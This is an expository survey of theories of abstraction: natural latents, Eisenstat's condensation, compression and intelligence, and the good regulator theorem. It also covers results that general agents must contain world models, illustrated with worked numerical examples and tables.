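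Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that any mediator Bob might choose will determine it. Bob could choose X₁ itself, because once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so the guarantee requires X₁ to determine Alice's latent. He could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

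This direction requires Alice's latent to mediate, as a reader noted in the discussion of *Natural Latents*. Otherwise, Alice could choose a constant, which any latent determines but which explains nothing.

The converse also relies on Bob being free to make strange choices. For example, he could use East's complete record as his explanation of the weather, even though it would explain almost nothing. If we knew more about the latents that real learners use, Alice might get her guarantee from a latent that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that a natural latent is necessary only "absent further constraints".

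Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will outlast the theory it belongs to. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a later theory fully explains how those parts are related, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the latents in the new one. This guarantees that a translation exists but not that anybody can find it, and they acknowledge that the agents would still have the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

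### Approximate natural latents and the coin example

Since real parts rarely meet the conditions exactly, Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. The mediation error is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other once the latent is known, which they define as a KL divergence. The redundancy error for a part is the entropy that remains in the latent after someone has seen only that part. With two parts, the theorem becomes

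entropy of R given M ≤ mediation error of M + redundancy error of R for X₁ + redundancy error of R for X₂.

In the worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and finds the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias is the mediator, with zero error, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the approximately redundant variable.

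The first batch determines this median exactly. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, averaged over possible biases. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. After 1,000 flips, Carol knows the bias to within about 0.03, so the two batches' medians may disagree if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias falls in that range with probability of about 0.06, and the median is then uncertain by roughly 1 bit.

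If Carol uses 0.058 bits as the redundancy error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, so someone who knew the bias could guess the median correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. Carol can halve the bound to 0.058 bits by using the first batch's actual error, which is zero. The true figure is lower, about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias is a better guide to the median than a second batch of flips.

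The general bound gets worse as the number of parts increases. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend comparing the first 500 with the last 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part.

### How noise limits natural latents

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects these conditions to older work in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner studied the largest redundant variable, which is the largest variable that two people can each calculate with certainty from their own observations. Aaron Wyner studied the smallest mediator, which is the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between two observations. The mutual information of the observations always lies between the sizes of these two variables. An exact natural latent exists only when all three quantities are equal. In the example of the two towns, each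 is 2 bits.

A little noise can create a large gap between mutual information and the size of the largest exactly redundant variable. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that one time in a hundred X₂ is an unrelated fair bit instead. X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the largest exactly redundant variable drops from 1 bit to 0 because every combination of values is now possible.

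This does little harm to the approximate theory. If X₁ is the latent, the mediation error is zero, and observing X₂ alone leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

Continuous quantities are harder to handle. A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), studies two views with a joint normal distribution, such as two noisy measurements of the same length. It uses a slightly more lenient redundancy error, the number of bits the second view reveals about the latent once the first is known. This error never exceeds the entropy in Wentworth and Lorell's definition, so the lower bounds also apply to their version. The table gives values calculated from the formulas in the two posts.

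| Correlation between the views | Bits shared | Bits in the simplest exact mediator | Redundancy error of that mediator | Lowest achievable value for the larger of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

As the views become more alike, the redundancy error of a latent that explains all their agreement rises towards half a bit. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but for nearly identical views at least one of the two errors must be about a fifth of a bit or more.

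The same half-bit appears in Wentworth and Lorell's example of the biased die. If Alice and Bob each roll the die the same number of times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit more information about it, however many times they each rolled.

An error matters more when the views share less information. At a correlation of 0.99, an error of 0.21 bits is about 7 per cent of the shared information. At 0.5, an error of 0.08 bits is about 40 per cent, so any latent that captures much of what the views share has a comparatively large error. The result supports treating temperature as approximately natural, but it counts against expecting natural latents wherever two things are merely correlated.

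Another technical gap concerned latents that contain random noise of their own. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024) gave an earlier version of the translation argument that allowed such latents, but it guaranteed only that Alice's latent was a function of Bob's plus independent noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists with comparable errors. They published a proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report finding a fatal flaw in the proof while working through it for about 20 hours to try to improve its bound.

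*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026. According to a comment on it, the noise-free latent needs some leeway because a noisy latent can switch between two summaries by coin toss, reaching intermediate combinations of errors that no single summary matches exactly.

### When the agents only nearly agree

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell had already found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that near agreement isn't enough.

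In the counterexample, somebody sends a million random bits through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50), so the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For Alice, the message itself is a natural latent, with an error of around a billionth of a bit. An empty latent is natural for Bob to about the same accuracy, so their latents differ by a million bits.

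Several readers doubted that this was a defect. A short scientific paper can change how researchers divide up a whole subject, so a small amount of evidence ought sometimes to change which latents are natural. Another suggestion was that a sensible agent would use separate latents for the two hypotheses about the channel, instead of looking for one latent to cover the mixture. Alice and Bob also disagree so much that Alice would need evidence favouring Bob's view by a factor of about 10^15 before she took it as seriously as her own.

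The counterexample still shows that a KL divergence that is small compared with the size of the system does not guarantee that the latents are close. This matters most for agents of unequal ability, such as a person and a much more capable AI system, because the better predictor will assign different probabilities.

Wentworth and Lorell have proposed several repairs, including measuring closeness differently and defining natural latents over a single true distribution instead of each agent's own beliefs. They also proved a bound on how much a particular latent, made by redrawing each part at random given the others, changes when the distribution changes, but they call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of parts. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, they said that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the lengths of their programs, doesn't have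 the problem.

### Whether a learner will represent the latent

The translation theorem concerns what Bob's latent determines, not how he stores it. If he memorizes East's whole record, the two rains are in it, but he may have no separate concept of rain. He may not have a mediator either, since he could make the same predictions from a table listing the probability of every combination of observations.

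Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons, which they call intuitive, to expect learners to represent natural latents. A system with limited bandwidth benefits from passing on the smallest summary that still predicts one part from the other, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system that may lose some of its inputs benefits from tracking facts that every input contains, and a natural latent includes all of those facts. Both reasons depend on pressures that act on the learner, so they don't follow from the theorems. Whether trained networks converge in practice is a separate empirical question. In the discussion, one of the authors wrote that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models is probably deeply confused.

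Adragna, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised the opposite worry, that there are too many natural latents. The features common to all dogs may be a natural latent over the dogs in some collection, but the features common to the grey three-legged ones may be a natural latent too. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the theorems don't indicate which groups should have a concept. One answer is that information spread over more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given agent, so "dog" is more likely to be a useful concept than "grey three-legged dog". The owner of a grey three-legged dog is an exception because she meets that dog every day, so the choice of latent again depends on the agent's circumstances.

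### Who chooses the parts

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. The natural latent can change if the division does. In the example of the two towns, a forecaster might compare the morning with the afternoon instead of East with West. Each half-day's record contains that half-day's rain and both winds, so the two winds are now the natural latent, and the rain is a private detail of each half-day.

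| Parts | Natural latent | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| East; West | Morning rain and afternoon rain | Both winds |
| Morning; afternoon | East's wind and West's wind | All the rain |

Each latent contains 2 bits and satisfies both conditions exactly, and the two latents are independent of each other. The weather and everyone's predictions are the same in both rows. The latent depends on whether someone wants to predict one town from the other or the afternoon from the morning, so a purpose can determine the abstraction by determining the parts.

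Wentworth answers a more general form of this objection by arguing that physics supplies a strongly preferred division. Influences are local, so it makes sense to treat small patches of space and time as the basic variables, and no sensible observer would use variables that mix several distant patches. This excludes many contrived divisions, but perhaps also some useful ones. For example, physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the centre of mass depends on all the particles.

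Locality doesn't determine which row of the table to use either, since towns and half-days are both ordinary regions of space and time. Dividing the system into the four smallest patches, one for each half-day in each town, doesn't help. East's morning and West's afternoon have nothing in common, so only a constant is redundant across all four patches. A constant doesn't explain why East's wind is the same all day, so this division has no natural latent. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such overlaps by using several latent variables instead of one.

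Wentworth and Lorell can accept both rows, because they don't claim that the world has only one natural latent. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents, so a language could have words for both rain and wind. Once two people are talking about the same parts, their goals no longer affect which latent is natural. But that latent may not be what either of them cares about. A sailor in East needs to know East's wind, which the comparison between the towns leaves out. A reader of the 2025 paper made the same point about human concerns in general, many of which involve things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining.

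## Condensation and why the shortest description is not the most usable

The sailor in East could losslessly compress the complete weather record instead of summarizing it, which would keep East's wind. The compressed record would be short but awkward to consult. Suppose a questionnaire has five questions, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" equally likely for each. Storing the answers separately takes 2 bits each, or 10 bits in all. There are only 3^5 = 243 possible sets of answers, so a clerk can number the sets and store one 8-bit number. This saves 2 bits, but looking up the third answer now generally requires reading and decoding all 8 bits instead of reading just 2.

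Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) concerns descriptions that are easy to consult. In his review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski points out that compression minimizes only total length, so the shortest program that prints some data may be an elegant scientific theory of the data or code that nobody can read. Eisenstat still counts bits, but only those in the part of a description that someone has to retrieve to answer a particular set of questions.

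### Notebooks at an information desk

Demski imagines an information desk with a fixed list of questions that visitors may ask. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. Shelf space doesn't count, and neither does the work the clerk does after opening the notebooks.

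For example, suppose the answers to two questions, A and B, take 10 bits each and have 4 bits in common. Together they contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 bits.

| Arrangement | Cost of A alone | Cost of B alone | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compressed notebook with both tags | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One notebook for each answer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A shared notebook of 4 bits and a private one of 6 bits for each answer | 10 | 10 | 16 |
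| Entropy of the answers | 10 | 10 | 16 |

Shannon's bound applies here too, so the average number of bits needed to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. The shared-notebook arrangement meets this bound every time. In Demski's version, the shared notebook covers differential equations, which a clerk needs to answer questions about either fluid mechanics or population dynamics.

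A reader of the review worried that the best arrangement might be one notebook per question, which would make notebooks a poor model of concepts. If visitors always asked one question at a time, no arrangement would do better. One notebook per question does worse only when someone asks both questions, because the clerk then fetches the 4 common bits twice.

The case for shared notebooks therefore depends on visitors asking several questions at once, an assumption Demski finds artificial. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one complicated question. A more flexible desk could also keep a separate notebook for every combination of questions. In the example, these would be notebooks of 10, 10 and 16 bits, and the clerk would only ever fetch one. Retrieval would take as little effort as it does with the shared notebook, but the desk would have no shared concepts.

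Demski suggests fixing this by counting storage too. Keeping a notebook for every combination takes 36 bits, while the shared notebook and the two private ones take 16. The waste grows quickly with the number of questions, since ten questions have 1,023 combinations. A single compressed file is best if only storage matters, and a notebook for every combination is best if only retrieval matters. Demski expects a theory of abstraction to lie between the two.

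In this example, the shared and private notebooks together are as short as the best compressed file, because "all the questions" is one of the sets for which they meet the bound. So the most usable description can also be one of the shortest, although most of the shortest are not very usable.

### Latent variables and the conditioned score

Eisenstat's paper uses random variables instead of written text. The answers become given variables, or givens, and the notebooks become latent variables. The tags become a contribution relation, which specifies which latents contribute to which givens. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it. Latents don't have to be functions of the givens, so they can represent new concepts that nobody could define in existing terms.

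A latent that contributes to every given is called the top latent, and one that contributes to a single given is a bottom latent. Bottom latents contain the private details that natural latents leave out. If the givens are the weather records of East and West, for example, the two rains are the top latent and each town's wind is a bottom latent.

The simplest way to price a set of questions is to add up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to the answers. This simple score can charge too much. A notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the clerk has also fetched the one on differential equations, so it needn't explain them again. In general, whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, every notebook that has the same tags plus some others comes with it. The corresponding latents are "above" the original one. Eisenstat's conditioned score counts only what each latent adds to those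 above it:

conditioned score of a set of questions = Σ H(latent | latents above it)

The sum runs over the latents that contribute to at least one of the answers. Suppose A's private notebook contained the whole 10-bit answer instead of 6 bits. The simple score for A would be 4 + 10 = 14 bits, but the conditioned score would be 4 + 6 = 10 bits, because the shared notebook already contains 4 of those 10 bits.

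A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals the entropy of the answers for every set of questions.

### When perfect condensation is possible

Let X be the answers to some set of questions and L the latents that contribute to them. Since L determines X, the entropy of L equals the entropy of X plus any uncertainty about L that remains after seeing X. The excess cost therefore splits into two parts:

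conditioned score − H(X) = [conditioned score − H(L)] + H(L | X).

Neither part can be negative, so a perfect condensation needs both to be zero. H(L | X) is zero only if the answers reveal the latents completely. This must hold even when someone asks a single question, so each given variable must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it. The part in brackets is zero only if the latents above each latent account for all its dependence on the others. Eisenstat proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

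They are closely related to redundancy and mediation, but they allow several latents to overlap. Condensation can therefore handle the two towns' four half-day records, which have no natural latent. It can use four latents of 1 bit each. The morning's rain contributes to both morning records, the afternoon's rain to both afternoon records, and each town's wind to that town's two records. The condensation is perfect because every record reveals the two latents that contribute to it and the four latents are independent.

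The table compares it with three other ways to store the same weather. In the running log, each entry records only what is new, so reading an entry requires all the earlier ones. The entries are in the order East's morning, East's afternoon, West's morning, West's afternoon.

| Records asked for | Entropy | One compressed file | Running log | One notebook per record | Two rains and two winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
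| East's morning | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| West's afternoon | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| East's morning and afternoon | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The running log has the structure of a model that predicts each item in a sequence from everything before it. It compresses the whole sequence perfectly and handles questions about the beginning efficiently, but answering a question about the last record requires reading twice as much as it should. All the arrangements except one notebook per record compress the data equally well, and they differ only in how much someone must read to answer a question about part of it.

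Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose the questions are how two fair coins landed and whether they match. Each answer has 1 bit of entropy, but any two determine the third, so all three together have only 2 bits. Any two answers are also independent. A latent that contributed to both would have to be a function of each one separately, so it could only be a constant. That leaves three separate 1-bit latents, one for each answer, for a total of 3 bits when someone asks all three questions. Meeting the 2-bit bound would require a shared latent containing −1 bits. Demski says the general difficulty arises because the measure of information shared by several variables can be negative.

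### How far two condensations must agree

Eisenstat's exact theorem states that if two people perfectly condense the same givens, their latents must correspond. For any set of questions, each condensation has a latent tagged with exactly those questions. That latent and all the latents above it in either condensation together determine their counterparts in the other.

With two questions, this follows because natural latents over the same parts determine each other. The top latent of a perfect condensation is natural, since each answer determines it and the answers are independent given it.

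The theorem compares bundles because the individual latents needn't match. One person's private notebook for A may contain 6 bits, while another's contains the whole 10-bit answer. The smaller notebook determines the larger one only when combined with the shared notebook.

When two condensations are only nearly perfect, information that belongs in one latent can end up in its neighbours. Eisenstat's approximate theorem allows for this by comparing a bundle in one condensation with a somewhat larger group of latents in the other. The bound on the mismatch loosens as the answers leave more uncertainty about the latents, and as the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents above them don't explain.

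Sometimes the pieces of two good summaries don't match one to one. Suppose somebody takes 1,000 random steps left or right. One observer notes the walker's position after step 500, and another notes it after steps 480 and 520. The position at step 500 typically varies by about 22 steps, but by only about 3 given the positions at steps 480 and 520. So the second observer can reconstruct the first one's note fairly well, but only by using both of their own.

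Condensations and natural latents can also be converted directly into each other. A natural latent becomes a condensation when it serves as the top latent and each part of the world serves as its own bottom latent. For any set of questions, the excess description length is then at most the latent's mediation error plus its largest redundancy error. An exact natural latent therefore gives a perfect condensation.

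In the other direction, we can take any group of givens and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. In a perfect condensation, the givens are independent conditional on this collection, and the collection can be recovered from the group even if any one given is missing. This recovery condition is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, which requires each given to be enough by itself. For the four half-day records, the collection is the two rains and the two winds. Any three records determine all four bits, but a single record determines only two. The collection is a full natural latent if the latents that contribute to every given in the group contain everything the givens share.

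### Noise and the mix of questions

The best arrangement can depend on how often visitors ask each set of questions. In the example with 10-bit answers, if 30 per cent of visitors ask a single question and the rest ask both, separate notebooks require an average of 17 bits and the single compressed notebook requires 16. If half the visitors ask a single question, separate notebooks require only 15. The arrangement with the shared notebook never requires more bits than either of these for any visitor, so a designer can choose it over them without knowing the proportions. The same is true of any perfect condensation, because no other arrangement requires fewer bits for any set of questions.

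The proportions matter again when perfect condensation is impossible, as it is for most noisy data. In Demski's example, the top latent is a coin's bias and the givens are the individual flips. Suppose a coin lands on its favoured side nine times in ten, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Recording the favoured side in a shared notebook takes 1 bit, and each flip then adds 0.469 bits.

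| Flips asked about | Entropy | Cost with the shared notebook | Cost with one notebook per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 3.34 | 5 |

You can't tell from a single flip which side the coin favours, so someone who asks about one flip has to read more than the flip itself. If every visitor asks about either one flip or three, the shared notebook reduces the average amount of reading only if fewer than about 56 per cent ask about one. Whether "the favoured side" is a worthwhile concept therefore depends on what people ask.

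The dependence is weaker if one observation nearly settles the value of the latent. Suppose a cluster of points lies somewhere on a circular track with 1,024 positions, and each point is equally likely to be at the cluster's centre, one position before it or one position after it. The centre takes 10 bits to record, and seeing a single point leaves only 1.58 bits of uncertainty about it. With a notebook for the centre, a visitor who asks about one point has to read 11.58 bits instead of 10, but a visitor who asks about two reads 13.17 instead of 20. If every visitor asks about one or two points, the notebook reduces the average amount read unless more than about 81 per cent ask about only one. This may be why it seems so natural to have words for clusters, since one example is usually enough to show roughly where the cluster is.

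Noise causes more trouble when the notebooks contain actual strings of bits. *Condensation* presents the notebooks as the algorithmic version of the theory, and *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 per cent of the bits are 1s. Ideally, a top notebook would state the 70 per cent and each bit would have its own small notebook. But each notebook must contain at least 1 bit, so a string of 1,000 bits needs at least 1,000 bits of notebooks, even though a good compressor would need only about 881. The saving requires storing the bits in groups, and with groups of 100, answering a question about a single bit means fetching about 88 bits. The post mentions an approach of Eisenstat's, perhaps unfinished, in which the top latent supplies probabilities for the others and the score uses those probabilities to measure their size, so that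 a notebook could count as a fraction of a bit.

### Who chooses the questions

Demski prefers to read the givens as questions somebody is interested in, rather than as raw observations. On that reading, purpose enters the theory before any condensing, so the resulting concepts depend on that purpose as well as on the world. Demski also reports that Eisenstat avoided calling the givens observable variables, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame.

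In the example of the two towns, what goes in each notebook depends on the list of questions. If visitors ask only for a town's complete record, the two rains can share one notebook, because nobody needs one without the other. A visitor who asked only about East's morning would then have to read 3 bits instead of 2. If the list contains the two rains and the two winds as four separate questions, the answers have nothing in common, and each gets its own notebook. Rain and wind are then separate concepts only because the person who wrote the list had already separated them.

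Adding a question can also remove the guarantee of agreement. Two independent coin flips condense perfectly into two notebooks, but if the list of questions also includes whether the flips match, no perfect condensation exists, even though the coins are the same.

The agents still don't need to agree on a complete set of goals. Under perfect condensation, people with the same list of questions reach corresponding latents even if they care about the answers to very different degrees. In Millidge's theory, by contrast, the weights on the queries affect which summary leaks least. The list also doesn't need to cover everything. Wentworth and Lorell similarly allow their agents to agree on only some of the variables in each agent's world model.

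But perfection is a demanding standard because it covers every possible set of questions. If nobody ever asks A and B together, separate notebooks work as well for every visitor as the shared one, so two sensible people may choose differently.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming this. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't yet achieve this, because whenever a perfect condensation exists, it is the correct one for those givens, up to relabelling. The theory's objectivity is still conditional on the choice of givens, which it leaves open.

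Demski sees two possible uses for condensation in AI research. Researchers could treat the internal activations of a neural network as givens and condense them into features that people can understand, or they could try to build networks that organize information in this way from the start. He doesn't claim that condensation is a complete theory of concepts or thinking, and one of his main reservations is that it ignores how much computation is needed.

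Chess shows how serious this omission is. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a clerk with unlimited time needs only a short notebook containing the rules. Notebooks on pins, forks or passed pawns would add nothing that the clerk couldn't work out. Human players need those concepts because they can't search the whole game, and a theory that counts only the effort of retrieval leaves out the work they save.

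## Does pursuing goals require compressing the world into a model?

Knowing the rules of chess doesn't make someone a good player. In general, knowing how a world works is different from acting well in it. We can therefore ask separately whether compressing the world makes a system competent, and whether a competent system must contain a compressed model.

### From compression to competence

AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the lengths of programs to decide what to expect. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops those that contradict what it has seen. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits when written for a chosen reference machine. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights, assuming it will choose its later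 actions in the same way.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's past observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1. Action A earns 0.1 only if the shorter program is right, and action B earns x only if the longer one is right. Apart from a common factor, A is worth 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and B is worth x. AIXI therefore chooses A if x is 0.5 but B if x is 1, even though the shorter program has eight times the weight in both cases. An agent that kept only the shortest program that fits its observations would choose A both times.

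AIXI adds rewards and the rule "take the action with the highest value" to a compressor. If it took the action with the lowest value instead, it would predict just as well but do as badly as possible. Without any rule for choosing, it would only predict. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every program. AIXI therefore also doesn't show that a practical system that compresses well will plan well.

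In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence:

universal intelligence of policy π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward there, which is at most 1. How far an environment can be compressed determines its weight in the sum, but the measure does not depend on how the agent gets its results. A lookup table that happened to do well in many simple environments would score as highly as a planner with the same results.

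Researchers have looked for a connection between compression and competence in language models. These models predict the next piece of a text, and their predictions can be used to compress data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress image patches to 43 per cent of their original size and speech recordings to 16 per cent. The standard format PNG compressed the images to 59 per cent, and FLAC compressed the speech to 30 per cent. Chinchilla's figures leave out the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up far more space than the data. The experiment also didn't test whether better compressors do better at tasks.

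Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, using about 30 public models and 12 benchmarks. In each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics), models that needed fewer bits per character for text from outside their training data had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95. Bigger models with more training tend to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that compression causes the skill. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models, which are no longer general-purpose compressors.

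A language model that compresses text better can perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version trained on more text did over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks. Learning to predict text seems to give a model much of the knowledge it needs for these tasks, but its performance also depends on how its developers train it afterwards.

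### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) made the best-known argument that competence requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds to the extent that the outcomes have low entropy.

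For example, suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm, and a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at a steady temperature. On warm days it stays at 20 °C. On cold days a low heater setting also gives 20 °C, while a high setting gives 25 °C. If the gardener always uses the low setting on cold days, the temperature has zero entropy. Always using the high setting gives 1 bit. Tossing a coin on each cold day gives 0.81 bits, which is worse than the two fixed policies' average of 0.5 bits. In general, choosing at random never beats the best fixed policy, so the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way.

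Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem yields only a rule that assigns a response to each state of a system, and they call this rule a model of the system. But the rule may assign the same response to every state. If one heater setting kept a greenhouse at 20 °C in all weather, the gardener could leave it there and know nothing about the weather. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to be useful either, since a greenhouse that froze every night would also have an entropy of zero. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial, and in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth considers the title and summary of the 1970 paper extremely misleading.

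Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem in stages. In an intermediate version, the regulator has imperfect knowledge of the system, so its best response depends on the probabilities of the system's possible states given its observations. The regulator still doesn't have to store those probabilities, because it may need only the response. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to noisier settings.

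In the full repair, the regulator has to summarize what it has learned before it knows which task the summary will serve. Suppose a forecaster observes the sky and writes a note, and a colleague later uses only that note to accept or refuse a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the note needs only 1 bit, to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet can come at any odds, forecasts of 60 and 70 per cent will sometimes call for different decisions, so the note has to distinguish them. When the later tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that never makes the result worse contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the observations. As Wentworth puts it, an information bottleneck can force the use of a model. Without the bottleneck, the forecaster could hand over photographs of the sky instead.

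### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its environment changes. They assume nothing about the size of the agent's memory. The agent faces a single decision, which affects its utility but not the environment. An intervention changes the environment, for example by fixing or shifting a variable's value or hiding the variable from the agent. The agent knows what has changed and chooses a new policy.

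The theorem covers almost all tasks of this kind in which the best decision depends on the environment. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its policies determine a causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

In the proof, we work out the probabilities by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it has an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. We tell it that someone will force rain with probability f and otherwise leave the weather alone. If it starts taking the umbrella when f reaches 0.375, the total chance of rain at that point must be one half. The natural chance of rain, p, therefore satisfies 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

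Changes can also reveal the direction of causation. A barometer falls as a storm approaches, and you can't tell from records of the two which causes which. But a competent sailor who is told that somebody turned the needle by hand will ignore the reading.

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the utility it loses, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how the errors depend on the loss. They also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret (the utility lost compared with the best policy). Finding that policy still requires maximization, as in AIXI.

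### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to agents whose actions change the world in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Developers now use the term more broadly, for anything from learned simulators to video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes.

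They assume a world with finitely many states, all of them reachable from one another, and probabilities that never change. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For a deterministic agent of this kind, they prove that anyone who can query its policy can estimate every P with an error of at most

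√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The queries are goals that make the agent choose between two predictions. For example, suppose a worn button works with probability 0.3, and a robot has to press it ten times. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and the button then works at most r times, or if it first turns right and the button then works more than r times. The chance that the button works at most twice is 38 per cent, and the chance that it works at most three times is 65 per cent. The best robot therefore turns right when r is 2 or less, and left when r is 3 or more. Someone who sees only where the robot switches from right to left can work out that the button's probability of working is between about 0.26 and 0.36.

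A robot with δ = 0.4 could also turn left when r is 2. Turning left gives it a 38 per cent chance of success, and it needs only about 37 per cent, which is 60 per cent of the best possible chance (62 per cent). The estimate gets less precise as δ rises and more precise as the goals get longer. The table gives the error bound in a few cases.

| Probability P | Depth n | Allowed failure δ | Largest error |
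|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0015 |

An agent that can pursue goals of depth 1,000 must have fairly accurate information about common transitions, even if it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. In the last row, the error bound is larger than the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about very rare events.

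Agents that care only about the next step do not need a world model. To act optimally, they need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy is not enough to derive any useful bound on these probabilities.

An experiment tested the recovery procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that good average performance can be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a small world that the agent sees completely.

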